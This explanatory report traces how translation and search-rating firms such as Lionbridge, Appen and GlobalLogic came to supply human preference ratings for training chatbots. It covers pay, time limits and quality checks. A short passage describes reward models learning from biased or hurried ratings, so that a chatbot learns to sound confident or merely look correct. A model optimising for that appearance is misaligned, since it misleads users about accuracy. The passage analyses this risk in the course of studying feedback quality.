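# How the translation industry became a supplier of human feedback for language models

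## How translation is bought and checked, and where human feedback enters model training

Language service providers are companies that sell translation, localization (adapting a product or text to the language and customs of a particular market) and related language work. Freelancers do most of this work. A number of these companies now also sell human feedback, which means people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of a language model's output. AI developers use this feedback to train or test the model. The people who supply it are called annotators, and any outside company that provides annotators or their work to a developer is called a vendor.

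How much translation contributed to this feedback trade is debatable. Translation companies already had large pools of paid linguists and routines for testing them and marking their work. But the early feedback projects whose staffing is documented hired through a general freelance marketplace and AI data companies, which were set up to supply labelled data for machine learning. Private contracts in both fields are mostly confidential, so the strongest evidence about translation comes from public institutions, which have to publish their terms, and the strongest evidence about early feedback comes from research papers.

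### From the buyer to the freelancer

A manufacturer that needs a manual in thirty languages usually hires a large language service provider, which passes some of the languages to smaller agencies, which pass the files to freelancers. 1-StopAsia, a company in the middle of this chain, handles Asian languages for other language companies. In *The State of Language Operations Outsourcing 2025/2026* (2026), it reports taking in more than 4,500 projects a month and attributes its growth to existing clients that sent it more of their own customers' work. Between September 2025 and February 2026, about 85% of its projects arrived through online platforms, where a supplier logs in and accepts or declines each job. In the previous six months, about three quarters had come by email. These figures cover one firm and come from a document it wrote for clients.

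Public contracts have the same layers. The European Commission's guide for outside translators, *Your Guide to Working with DGT* (2025), explains where contractors can find their rank in a "cascade" and the list of subcontractors the Commission has accepted for them. In a cascade, the buyer offers work to contractors in order of rank. Under the European Parliament's *Instructions for Main Contractors* (2026), a main contractor has two working hours to accept an assignment and pays €500 for each refusal it cannot justify by a full workload.

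A freelancer at the end of a subcontracting chain may never deal with the buyer. Formally, a provider remains fully responsible for any work it subcontracts under ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard known as ISO 17100.

AI work has started to pass down the same chain. 1-StopAsia reports that requests for annotation, validation and training data became a distinct activity among its software customers in the six months to February 2026. In the same period, its clients in regulated industries began to require written confirmation that only people had produced their translations.

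### Pay by the word, and the discount for repeats

Buyers still ask suppliers to measure the work in words, according to 1-StopAsia. Some European institutions count pages instead. In its *Tender Specifications*, published in October 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union asks for a single all-inclusive price per page of 1,500 characters, not counting spaces. Either way, translators are paid by volume, so spending longer on a difficult sentence doesn't earn them more.

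Buyers seldom pay the headline rate for a whole text. They pay less for sentences that match or resemble ones already translated, on the reasoning that the translator has less to do. Software finds these matches by comparing the new text with a translation memory, a database that stores each finished sentence with its translation, and gives every segment a percentage. An identical sentence is a 100% match, an identical sentence in identical surroundings is often labelled a 101% match, and a sentence that differs by a few words scores lower.

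For example, a 10,000-word job at $0.10 a word pays $1,000 without a discount. If 4,000 of the words are repeats paid at a quarter of the rate, the job pays $600 for the 6,000 new words and $100 for the repeats, for a total of $700, or an average of seven cents a word.

| How the buyer treats the 4,000 repeated words | Pay for the repeats | Pay for the whole job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full rate | $400 | $1,000 |
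| A quarter of the rate | $100 | $700 |
| A fifth of the rate | $80 | $680 |
| No pay | $0 | $600 |

The one-fifth figure comes from a 2016 report in the trade news outlet Slator that the Court of Justice paid 20% of the full rate for exact matches, 30% for matches of 82 to 99%, and 50% for matches of 65 to 81%. Slator called the 20% generous compared with what many private buyers paid.

Language service providers can also pass their clients' discounts on to translators and revisers. Law Insider, an online collection of contract clauses, includes one that entitles a provider to do this and to pay nothing for 100% and 101% matches. This single example doesn't show how common such clauses are. 1-StopAsia reports that the automatic exclusion of 101% matches from what it can bill has risen by about 25%, through platform settings that clients choose and do not negotiate for each job.

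In a sample document from the European Parliament, 174.08 pages count as 65.77 for a translator into Croatian after re-used text is deducted. The contractor is still responsible for the quality of the entire text, and must take the time to read and check even the deducted segments, including exact matches, unless the Parliament has said to leave them alone.

### Tests, a second reader and a scorecard

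Translators usually have to qualify before any of this work begins. ISO 17100 accepts any one of three backgrounds: a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. Buyers may also set their own test. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives selected candidates an unpaid translation test, which is marked without the candidate's name. The Court rejects anyone who scores below 50 out of 100 before it looks at their price.

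Above that line the Court weighs quality at 60% and price at 40%. It divides each candidate's quality mark by the best mark in the competition, and the lowest price offered by the candidate's own price. A candidate who gets the best mark and charges 25% more than the cheapest scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the cheapest candidate's mark is 80% of the best, that candidate scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. So a clearly better translator can charge more and still win, though not much more.

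ISO 17100 distinguishes between checking and revising a translation. Translators check their own work by rereading the finished text. In a revision, a reviser compares the translation with the original to see whether it suits the agreed purpose. The reviser needs a translator's qualifications and experience in the subject. The standard calls for a second person to do the revising, according to the *17100 Translation Services Review* by the Association of Translation Companies, a British trade body.

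Machine translation has made it unclear how this rule applies. The 2015 text does not cover post-editing, in which a person corrects raw machine output, and ATC describes a debate over whether post-editing counts as revision or only produces a first draft that still needs a reviser. A working group has drafted a second edition of ISO's *Translation services*, which will replace the 2015 text.

The buyer may then mark the translation it receives. At the European Parliament, an evaluator takes a random sample from each assignment, records every error by type and severity, and calculates a mark out of 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a similar scheme. The Parliament deducts half the price for a mark from 30 to 59 and the full price for a mark below 30, unless the contractor supplies an acceptable corrected version. In its sample invoice, a 50% deduction reduces the payment for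 78 pages at €15 each from €1,170 to €585.

The contractor can see each error in context and has five working days to ask for an explanation. The evaluator receives the files without names. Once a contractor has delivered 500 pages in a language combination, the European Commission also computes a monthly "pass share" from the quality ratings. CIOL, the British professional body for linguists, describes an ISO standard on evaluating translations that includes sampling advice and ready-made scorecards.

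These examples show what the translation trade can do when a demanding public buyer pays for it, but they don't show that a private client of a small agency gets the same care.

### From one judgement to a trained model

Human feedback enters late in the training of a language model. By then, the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, to do so. People first wrote good answers to sample prompts, the model trained on those answers, and comparisons came next.

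Suppose a user asks how to contest a parking fine, and the model produces two responses, A and B. An annotator reads both and decides which is better, following guidelines, which are the buyer's written instructions on how to judge. The decision is a preference judgement. The developer collects many thousands of them and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the judgements is a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

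P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Training starts from rough scores and adjusts them to fit the judgements. For each pair, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is a response's score. The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and about 2.13 when it is two points behind. Lowering the total penalty raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

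The last step involves no annotators. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on judgements about some 33,000 prompts, then ran 256,000 rounds of this step on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. A mistaken pattern in the judgements can therefore affect answers that no annotator saw.

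### What noise and bias do to the score

The formula does not tie r to truth or usefulness. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as representing whatever the annotators reacted to in the responses they saw, and describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Errors in the annotators' judgements end up in r, and the damage depends on whether those errors are random or biased in one direction.

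Random errors shrink the estimated gaps. Suppose A should lead by two points and win 88% of comparisons, but tired annotators press the wrong button one time in five. A then wins about 73% of the recorded comparisons, and the lead that best fits them is one point. The order stays the same, and more comparisons give a steadier estimate of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend that the theory predicted still appeared, a little less cleanly. The suggested explanation is that when labels are noisy, it takes more of them for the errors to average out.

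*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human judgements in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are unreliable. It also notes that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, that a reward model can memorise wrong labels, and that later training amplifies the errors. There were no true answers to check the 39% against, so some of those judgements may reflect honest differences of opinion.

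Bias shifts r itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the risk that annotators will reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If they tend to reward that tone, confident responses score higher whatever their content, and the language model learns to sound sure. Another hundred thousand judgements from the same people would only reinforce the error. The buyer's instructions can also introduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward humility about what one can know, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

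Differences between groups of annotators cause a further problem. If annotators from Brazil and Portugal want different degrees of formality and a vendor delivers their judgements as one "Portuguese" batch, a single reward model r will settle somewhere between them and may suit neither group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out a result that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal what kinds of annotator are in a mixed pool, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

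### InstructGPT's labellers and the rival origin

The InstructGPT paper describes its annotators, whom it calls labellers, in unusual detail. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a general marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, an AI data company. They screened candidates by comparing the candidates' rankings and flagging of sensitive text with their own, aiming for about 75% agreement, and by grading the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with the labellers, and answered questions in a shared chat room.

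OpenAI's labellers worked almost entirely in English. A language classifier identified 96% of the data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more. The rest was in at least twenty other languages. OpenAI told labellers to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, but some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Most labellers lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

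The labellers' work was checked less than a translation is under a contract that includes a reviser. Most comparisons were judged by only one person to save money. When the researchers measured agreement, labellers chose the same way 72.6% of the time, while two people guessing between two responses would agree about half the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. It is hard to credit the screening with this level of agreement, though the test also looked for sensitivity to harmful content and so may still have been useful.

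Earlier OpenAI projects also relied on contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) thanks its contractors by name for the data used to train its models. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by browsing the web, 10 contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data and 46 from Surge AI, another AI data company, supplied the rest. OpenAI paid them by the hour after a paid trial. The five most productive contractors provided about half of the data.

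This is good evidence for the rival account. The two projects with named suppliers used a freelance marketplace and AI data companies, and their methods for testing and monitoring people need not have come from translation. But the evidence covers only one developer, working in English, at a time when a few dozen people were enough. The case for the language companies has to rest on the paid judging that firms such as Lionbridge and Appen did before chatbots, and on languages that a small English-speaking team could not cover.

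The same questions apply to each company. Is the person who makes the judgement paid by the word, the task or the hour, and what does that reward? Who checks the work, and does a second person ever look at it? Which languages does the project cover, and do the people working on each one speak it?

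## Lionbridge and Appen: from rating search results to rating chatbots

Search engines needed people in many countries to judge machine output long before chatbots did. Google has used paid raters since at least 2005, according to Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater*. It hired them through outside companies, including Lionbridge, a large American language service provider, and Butler Hill and Leapforce, which became part of Appen, an Australian supplier of language data.

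Search raters judge how well results answer a query, following the buyer's written guidelines. Lionbridge and Appen had organised this work for years before AI developers began to want human feedback, so both already had pools of experienced annotators. It is less clear how much translation contributed to building those pools.

### How search rating works

The rater in Search Engine Land's interview joined Lionbridge in May 2011 after answering an advertisement on Craigslist. Applicants had six days to pass two tests. The first required 24 essay answers on how to apply Google's rules to situations the rules did not cover. The second had 143 queries, each with a web page to rate, and the pass mark was 90% in each of four rating categories. The rater, who had studied literature at university, called the first test the hardest they had ever taken. Leapforce's exam seems to have been at least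 as hard. Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017) quotes a rater who had referred nine people for the job, all of whom failed the exam.

The exam covers Google's guidelines, which run to more than 160 pages. One section of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) is headed "Raters Must Represent the User". Danny Sullivan, writing for Google in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (2020), explains that raters use their judgement to represent their locale, which is a language as people use it in one place, such as Brazilian Portuguese. Raters are therefore supposed to set aside their personal taste. A Florida forecast is a useful result for someone in Tampa who searches for "weather", but a poor one for someone in Seattle.

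Lionbridge's rater graded pages on a scale from vital, through useful, relevant and slightly relevant, to off-topic or useless. One exam question paired the query "crispy cream" with a page about guitars of that name. The right answer was useful, because the spelling matched the guitars, but a hasty rater would take the query for a misspelt doughnut brand and call the page off-topic. If the user had typed "Krispy Kreme", the same page would have been off-topic.

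Other tasks put two lists of results side by side, one from the current version of Google and one from a version with a proposed change. Sullivan reports that Google ran 62,937 of these experiments in 2019, along with 383,605 search quality tests, and made more than 3,600 changes to search. A side-by-side task looks much like a preference judgement between two chatbot responses. But Google used the ratings to decide whether a change improved search, and Sullivan says they did not directly affect the rank of any page.

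Several people judged each task at Lionbridge, about six by the rater's guess. If they disagreed, the task came back to them and they debated it in written comments. A moderator, who was a promoted rater, settled the few disagreements that remained.

The gain from using six raters, rather than the single judgement behind most of InstructGPT's comparisons, depends on the raters judging independently. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. If they vote without conferring, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If four of them defer to whoever argues hardest, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though their recorded ratings agree perfectly.

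At Leapforce, some tasks were really performance checks whose answers Google had already settled. Raters who strayed too far from those answers could work only one hour a day until their scores improved. The checks catch careless raters, but they also train careful ones to give the answer Google expects, so they would not reveal a mistake in the guidelines. Raters also took weekly quizzes on changes to the rules. They told the news site Ars Technica that this could take a few hours a week, unpaid.

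Every type of task had an expected time. One exercise, Time to Rate, was used only to set these times, and accuracy did not count. Lionbridge put raters who missed their productivity goals on probation, during which they could not work, and fired those whose quality was too low. By the rater's account, "quality" meant finishing within the time limit and having few tasks returned after disagreements, neither of which measures whether a rating is right.

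### Why a localization company took the work

Lionbridge already listed "global search relevancy" among its services in its annual filing for 2007. In its annual report for 2010 (*Form 10-K*), the company described a network of more than 90,000 translators, interpreters, subject experts and web raters in over 100 countries.

Search companies that enter new countries need people who know what local users mean by their queries. Lionbridge already recruited and managed freelancers in those countries, and it told investors that its search work built on its "skills for managing on-demand resources across a wide range of global markets". It also had search companies as customers. Microsoft, which owns Bing, accounted for 20% of Lionbridge's revenue in 2010, and Google for 11%. Those shares cover everything the two companies bought, so they don't show how much either spent on rating. Lionbridge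 also mentions translating the constantly changing content of one client's international search site and advertising program, so at least one search company was buying translation from it.

Rating and translation were more separate at Lionbridge. The division for software development and testing handled search work, and the exam that the rater described in 2012 involved no translation.

Lionbridge's headline number also overstated its rating workforce. The company offered its search clients a "global community" of more than 90,000 bilingual professionals, but Search Engine Land found a figure of just over 4,500 search raters on Lionbridge's job page. Lionbridge also had about 4,500 employees at the time, so someone may have confused the two numbers.

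Lionbridge's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2013 reported a crowd of more than 100,000. Myers, in *Lionbridge Debuts Outsourcing Cloud for Enterprise Hiring*, describes a single online system through which large companies could hire Lionbridge's testing, translation and data workers. TransPerfect, one of Lionbridge's largest competitors, also advertises similar work. DataForce's *Online Data Rating and Validation for Multinational Technology Company* is a sales page about a client that wanted a large workforce of raters living in the relevant countries.

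### The sale of Lionbridge AI

The investment firm H.I.G. Capital took Lionbridge private in February 2017. H.I.G. Capital (2021) says it identified the AI division as a "core growth asset" and gave it its own executives, sales organisation and technology. In the same period, Lionbridge bought Gengo, a crowdsourced translation platform. In November 2020, TELUS International, the outsourcing arm of a Canadian telephone company, agreed to buy the division, Lionbridge AI, for about US$935 million. S&P Global (2021) reported the sale complete on 2 March 2021, after it had cleared a US foreign investment review.

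H.I.G. had paid US$360 million for all of Lionbridge, according to *Global BPO to Buy Lionbridge Data Annotation Business* (2020), an analysis by CSA Research, which follows the language industry. H.I.G. sold one division, Lionbridge AI, for 2.6 times as much and kept the translation business. Lionbridge AI had brought in around US$200 million in 2019, or 28% of the company's revenue, and was still growing. MultiLingual's *Lionbridge AI Unit Acquired by Canadian Telecom* puts the division's revenue for the first nine months of 2020 at US$175 million.

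The deal also separated the annotators from the translators. TELUS International took over the division's staff and the part of the crowd platform that handled annotation. Lionbridge kept translation, localization and interpreting.

TELUS International said it had a community of more than a million annotators, linguists and local speakers working in more than 300 languages and dialects, and that between 30,000 and 50,000 of them were working at any one time. That is 3% to 5% of those registered, about the same proportion as the older figures for search raters suggest.

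The smaller number matters more to a buyer who wants judgements in a particular language. The active group would average between 100 and 167 people per language if spread evenly over 300 languages, but demand is uneven. If ten large languages took half of the people, the other 290 would average between 52 and 86 each, and some of those people would be outlining objects in videos, which doesn't require a particular language. The claim to cover 300 languages may mean only that the company has worked in each of them at some time, or has names on file. CSA Research, writing in the same month, gave the figure as more than 200 languages.

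A company with a thousand registered people in a country can staff a project there faster than one that has to start by advertising. But being registered doesn't mean that those people are available, or that anyone has tested them recently.

The US$200 million in annual revenue, divided among 30,000 to 50,000 active workers, comes to $4,000 to $6,700 each, before Lionbridge took its share. Most of them must have worked few hours, earned low rates, or both.

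### Appen's route from speech data to Google

Appen started with speech technology. The linguist Julie Vonwiller founded it in Sydney in 1996, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appen (company)*. In *Data Management in Language Technology*, Smith recalls working there on speech recognition and text-to-speech software. She transcribed sounds, wrote rules for turning letters into sounds, and labelled parts of speech, which is work for linguists rather than translators.

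Appen merged in 2011 with Butler Hill, an American company whose founder, Lisa Braden-Harder, had worked on grammar checking at IBM. The merged company's profile on the job site Jobstreet lists search relevance evaluation alongside transcription and linguistic consulting. Appen bought Leapforce in November 2017 and Figure Eight, a general crowd work platform formerly called CrowdFlower, in 2019. Appen claims on a sales page that it helped Microsoft's Bing expand into new markets.

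Raters could keep the same job under a new employer. In June 2017 Leapforce split, and its largest project went to RaterLabs. The blog post *Leapforce, Raterlabs and Appen* (2018) is a rater's account of moving with the project. By January 2018 both companies belonged to Appen.

CSA Research ranked Appen sixth among the world's language service providers in 2020, but that label describes it only loosely. Appen gained search raters through Butler Hill and Leapforce and general crowdsourcing through Figure Eight, none of which was a translation agency. Its history therefore supports the rival account at least as well as the translation one.

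Like Lionbridge, Appen depended on a few very large buyers. On 20 January 2024 Google gave notice that it would end its contract, with all projects to stop by 19 March. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) reports that Google accounted for $82.8 million of its $273.0 million revenue in 2023, or 30%, and that the company had no prior knowledge of the decision. Appen's gross margin, which it defines as what remains after paying for the crowd, was 26% on the Google work, so about $61 million went on the raters and related costs. Appen couldn't have raised their pay by much unless Google paid more. Three weeks later, Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) announced further cuts to limit the damage from losing the contract.

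Appen has since become largely a Chinese business. Its *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reports revenue of $230.8 million for 2025, with revenue up 75% in China and down 21% in the rest of the world. In the first half of 2026, the China division, which also covers Japan and Korea, earned $76.2 million of Appen's $119.9 million in revenue, according to its *H1 FY26 results* (2026). That was 64% of the total, up from 41% a year before. Revenue from everywhere else fell by 27% to $43.7 million, according to Appen's *Directors' report* (2026).

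Appen has some new business outside China. Appen (2026) told investors in April that it had won its first deals with two more developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but did not name them. Appen's *30 years at the intersection of human intelligence and AI* also claims 80% of the world's leading builders of language models as customers, without explaining which ones it counts as leading.

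The business that was once Lionbridge AI is harder to follow than Appen. It belongs to TELUS Digital, formerly TELUS International, which no longer publishes separate accounts for investors because TELUS has bought out its other shareholders.

### The same raters judge Bard

In January 2023 Google's raters began to receive tasks about AI. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six people who did this work through outside companies such as Appen and the consulting firm Accenture. Bard was Google's first public chatbot and the predecessor of Gemini. One Appen worker had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance. At Accenture, workers wrote example responses themselves, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare.

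The raters objected most to the deadlines and the subjects. Alba saw documents that allowed as little as three minutes to check an answer. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, and raters were not required to have expertise in them. One example in their instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, had been a Google rater for ten years. *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (Stackhouse, 2023) describes raters having two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to verify. Raters could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but an automated system could lock the accounts of those who handed back too many or worked too slowly, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. On the day of his statement, Senator Markey's office (2023) published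 a letter in which members of Congress warned AI companies that workers might have little time to assess a chatbot's answers.

Google told raters judging helpfulness that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check." They were to identify misleading content using what they already knew or a quick search. In one of Google's examples, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early, and Google treated this as a minor error for that question.

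That is a reasonable view of one wrong date, but a rater with three minutes will notice a mistake about a famous singer more easily than one about a blood pressure drug. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn to score answers by how correct they look to a hurried reader who doesn't know the subject.

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. The first point is fair, since a person can judge whether an answer is polite without knowing pharmacology. But the raters' instructions also included looking for inaccurate and misleading information.

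Google's wording on the second point doesn't show whether it trained Bard on the ratings or only tested it with them, because a rating used to train a reward model also affects the chatbot only indirectly. Both uses count as human feedback, but a bad rating does more lasting harm in training.

Google disputed that an AI system flagged raters for going over time, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not answer Alba's questions, and Accenture declined to discuss its clients. The raters could not ask Google questions but could only leave a comment on a task, and they did not know where their ratings went. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had answered their labellers' questions in a shared chat room.

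### What a three-minute task pays

If a time allowance also sets the pay, raters who exceed it earn less per hour. Suppose a company pays $14 an hour and counts a task as three minutes. The rater earns 70 cents for the task, however long it takes. A rater who spends five minutes on it earns $8.40 an hour, and one who takes the ten minutes that Stackhouse thought necessary earns $4.20.

| Minutes spent on a task that counts as three | Earnings per hour |
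| --- | --- |
| 2 | $21.00 |
| 3 | $14.00 |
| 5 | $8.40 |
| 10 | $4.20 |

It is unclear how often vendors paid in exactly this way. In Glassdoor's *SCAM* (2011), one angry, anonymous reviewer claims that Lionbridge cut the hours on raters' timesheets to match its expected task times, sometimes by more than half. The Bard raters had an hourly wage, so a slow one might earn the full $14 for a while and then lose access to the work. For someone who works 29 hours a week at $14.50, a week's lockout costs $420.50.

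Either way, a careful rater is worse off for taking extra minutes, as is a translator paid by the word. But a reviser may check the translation, while a second Bard rater given the same three minutes would probably miss the same wrong dose.

### The campaign over raters' pay

Appen's American raters had started to organise before Bard existed. In May 2022 the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, published an open letter asking Google to raise the raters' pay. At the time they earned roughly $10 to $13 an hour, according to Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). In January 2023 they got their first raise, to $14 or $14.50. The next month about 50 people rallied at Google's headquarters, where raters delivered a petition that more than 850 of them eventually signed.

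Part of the dispute was about the limit on raters' weekly hours. Under Google's standards, contract workers received health care and sick leave only if they worked on Google assignments for at least 30 hours a week and had access to its offices or internal systems. Appen capped its raters at 26 hours, then raised the cap after the rally to 29, one hour below Google's minimum.

Appen also promised $15 an hour by the end of 2023. *Better Pay for Data Workers*, a news item on the raise, reports that around 5,000 workers stood to gain, most of them at RaterLabs. Google said its suppliers decided pay and benefits, but the raters received their assignments directly from Google.

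In May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. The following month Appen dismissed him and five other raters, citing business conditions, shortly after emailing them offers of bonuses for longer hours. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) announced charges before the federal labour board against Google and Appen as joint employers. The six got their jobs back before the end of June, and Stackhouse later said they also received back pay.

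### GlobalLogic and the raters of Gemini

By then Google was also buying this kind of work from GlobalLogic, a technology services company owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", many of them teachers, and expanded to almost 2,000 people, mostly in the United States and working in English. These numbers come from workers who spoke to Varsha Bansal of the Guardian. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of labour, reproduces Bansal's article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

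Rating chatbots was much like rating search results. A rater received a prompt and two responses, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better, and marked violations. Colleagues rated the same cases, and those who disagreed met to resolve it. One worker said that the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". If that was common, some of the agreement among raters reflected who was more forceful.

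Time limits became stricter here too. One rater had 30 minutes for each task at first and 15 after about six months. Each response had roughly 500 words to read and check. If a task had two such responses, reading them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, so the time left for checking would fall from 26 minutes to 11.

In December 2024 Google also told contractors that raters could no longer skip a prompt because they lacked the expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google could have used those notes to give these ratings less weight, but there is no public account of whether it did. One rater had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was no expert on it. Google told the Guardian that ratings were one of many measures of how well its systems worked and did not directly affect its models. It had said much the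 same about Bard.

GlobalLogic paid better than Appen had. Its generalist raters started at $16 an hour, and its super raters, who usually had advanced degrees, started at $21. The 2017 rates in this comparison come from Search Engine Roundtable.

| Company and period | Hourly pay in the United States | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lionbridge, 2011–12 | $14.50 | Search Engine Land |
| Leapforce, 2017 | $13.50, or up to $17.40 for the best scores | Search Engine Roundtable |
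| Appen, before 2023 | about $10 to $13 | Michigan Public |
| Appen, early 2023 | $14 to $14.50 | Michigan Public |
| GlobalLogic, 2025 | from $16, or from $21 for super raters | Casilli |

The Lionbridge figure is one person's wage, so the table can't establish an exact trend. Still, an experienced Appen rater judging chatbot answers in 2023 earned $14.50, the same as a new Lionbridge rater judging search results in 2011, although consumer prices had risen by about a third.

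The labour disputes continued when the work moved to GlobalLogic. In January 2025 union members used the company's internal chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Emmet Fraizer, 2025) reports that two weeks later GlobalLogic banned social use of those channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, complained to Hitachi and lost his job within days. He took the matter to the federal labour board, which had too few members to rule on anything.

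Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic forbade workers who screened harmful content from asking each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. This restriction is a problem for buyers of feedback, because frequently changing guidelines produce doubtful cases, and raters who can't discuss those cases will each decide them differently.

In September 2025 almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about unequal pay and called for better conditions, according to an Agence France-Presse article reprinted in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints were the reason, and GlobalLogic had been laying people off all year. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers and holds them to a code of conduct.

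### What came from search rating, and what came from translation

The link between search rating and chatbot rating is well documented at Appen. Stackhouse and his colleagues were search raters who began receiving Bard tasks in the same job, for the same employer and client. Their work already involved long guidelines and timed tasks.

TELUS International acquired staff, annotators and a platform when it bought Lionbridge AI, according to the record of the sale. There is no evidence in that record that those annotators went on to rate chatbots.

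The link to translation is weaker. Lionbridge counted translators and raters in one network and later hired both through one system, so its experience managing freelancers in a hundred countries probably helped it win search work. But there is no sign that many of its translators became raters. The raters also did not work under the terms of a careful translation contract, which requires professional qualifications and a reviser.

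Google seems to have handled much of the quality control itself. It wrote the guidelines, sent out the assignments and, at Leapforce, decided the right answers to the test items. This would explain why Google did not need a language company for rating in English and could set up similar work at GlobalLogic, which had no background in translation and recruited schoolteachers.

A language company should have an advantage in languages other than English, but nearly all the raters who have spoken publicly worked in the United States and judged English. Nobody has published a comparable account of who rated Bard in languages such as Thai or Swahili, how long they had for each answer, or whether a second person checked it.

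## Gengo and Unbabel: crowd translation platforms that turned to AI data

Gengo and Unbabel both started with translation, whereas Lionbridge developed search rating alongside it. Gengo ran an online crowd of translators and later offered the same crowd to AI developers as annotators. Unbabel paired machine translation with human editors, and its researchers trained language models on corrections that linguists had already made.

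### How Gengo tested, paid and scored its translators

Matthew Romaine and Robert Laing founded Gengo in 2008 and ran it from Tokyo. Customers submitted text online, and the platform offered each job to translators who had qualified for that kind of work. Much of the text was what Slator calls "comparably low-visibility content", such as product descriptions and social media posts.

The jobs were usually short. insideBIGDATA's *Gengo AI Debuts Service Acquiring Advanced Multilingual Machine Learning Training Data* (2018) puts the average order at three hours, enough for a translator working at 300 words an hour to finish about 900 words.

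To join, applicants took a multiple-choice test and translated a short text. Gengo's *Quality guarantee*, a sales page, claims that only 3% passed. Gengo's *Test expectations* allowed no critical errors (those that change the meaning) and at most one medium error or three low ones. Reviewers stopped reading once an applicant exceeded the limit. Applicants had three attempts, and Gengo told them it wanted to reject unskilled or careless people, not to educate them. Gengo used the test to qualify translators, whereas ISO 17100 relies on degrees and years of experience.

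Customers paid by the word, and the rate depended on the quality tier. Lionbridge, which now runs the service, charges from $0.06 a word for Standard and from $0.12 for Advanced, whose translators have passed a harder test. Gengo's *Cheap Translation Services* shows $0.08 for both tiers, so the price must have varied by date or language. The basic price doesn't include review by a second linguist, which costs extra.

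Gengo set pay separately for each language pair, based partly on translators' cost of living. A personal blog post, Real Ways to Earn Money Online's *Become a Work at Home Translator For Gengo*, copies an older notice that offered three cents a word for Standard jobs and eight for the higher tier. Gengo paid translators only after the customer approved the work or 120 hours passed without an objection. The minimum PayPal withdrawal was $2, and the fee was at least $1.50.

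Gengo also had language specialists check a random sample of finished jobs. They recorded each error and its severity, and software turned the result into a mark from 0 to 10, with 7 as the minimum. A translator's overall score was a weighted average of the last ten marks, minus the standard deviation of the marks from the past three years. In Gengo's example, two translators both average 8.8, but one has a standard deviation of 1.0 and an overall score of 7.8, while the other has a standard deviation of 1.7 and an overall score of 7.1. Translators who fell below 5 could no longer take jobs in that language pair, while those at 8 or above got access to more projects.

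This was closer supervision than OpenAI's early labellers had, and cheaper than revising every text. But it depended on a specialist being able to point to an error. If an annotator labels an Arabic post as negative and the specialist thinks it is neutral, a low mark may reflect only a difference of opinion.

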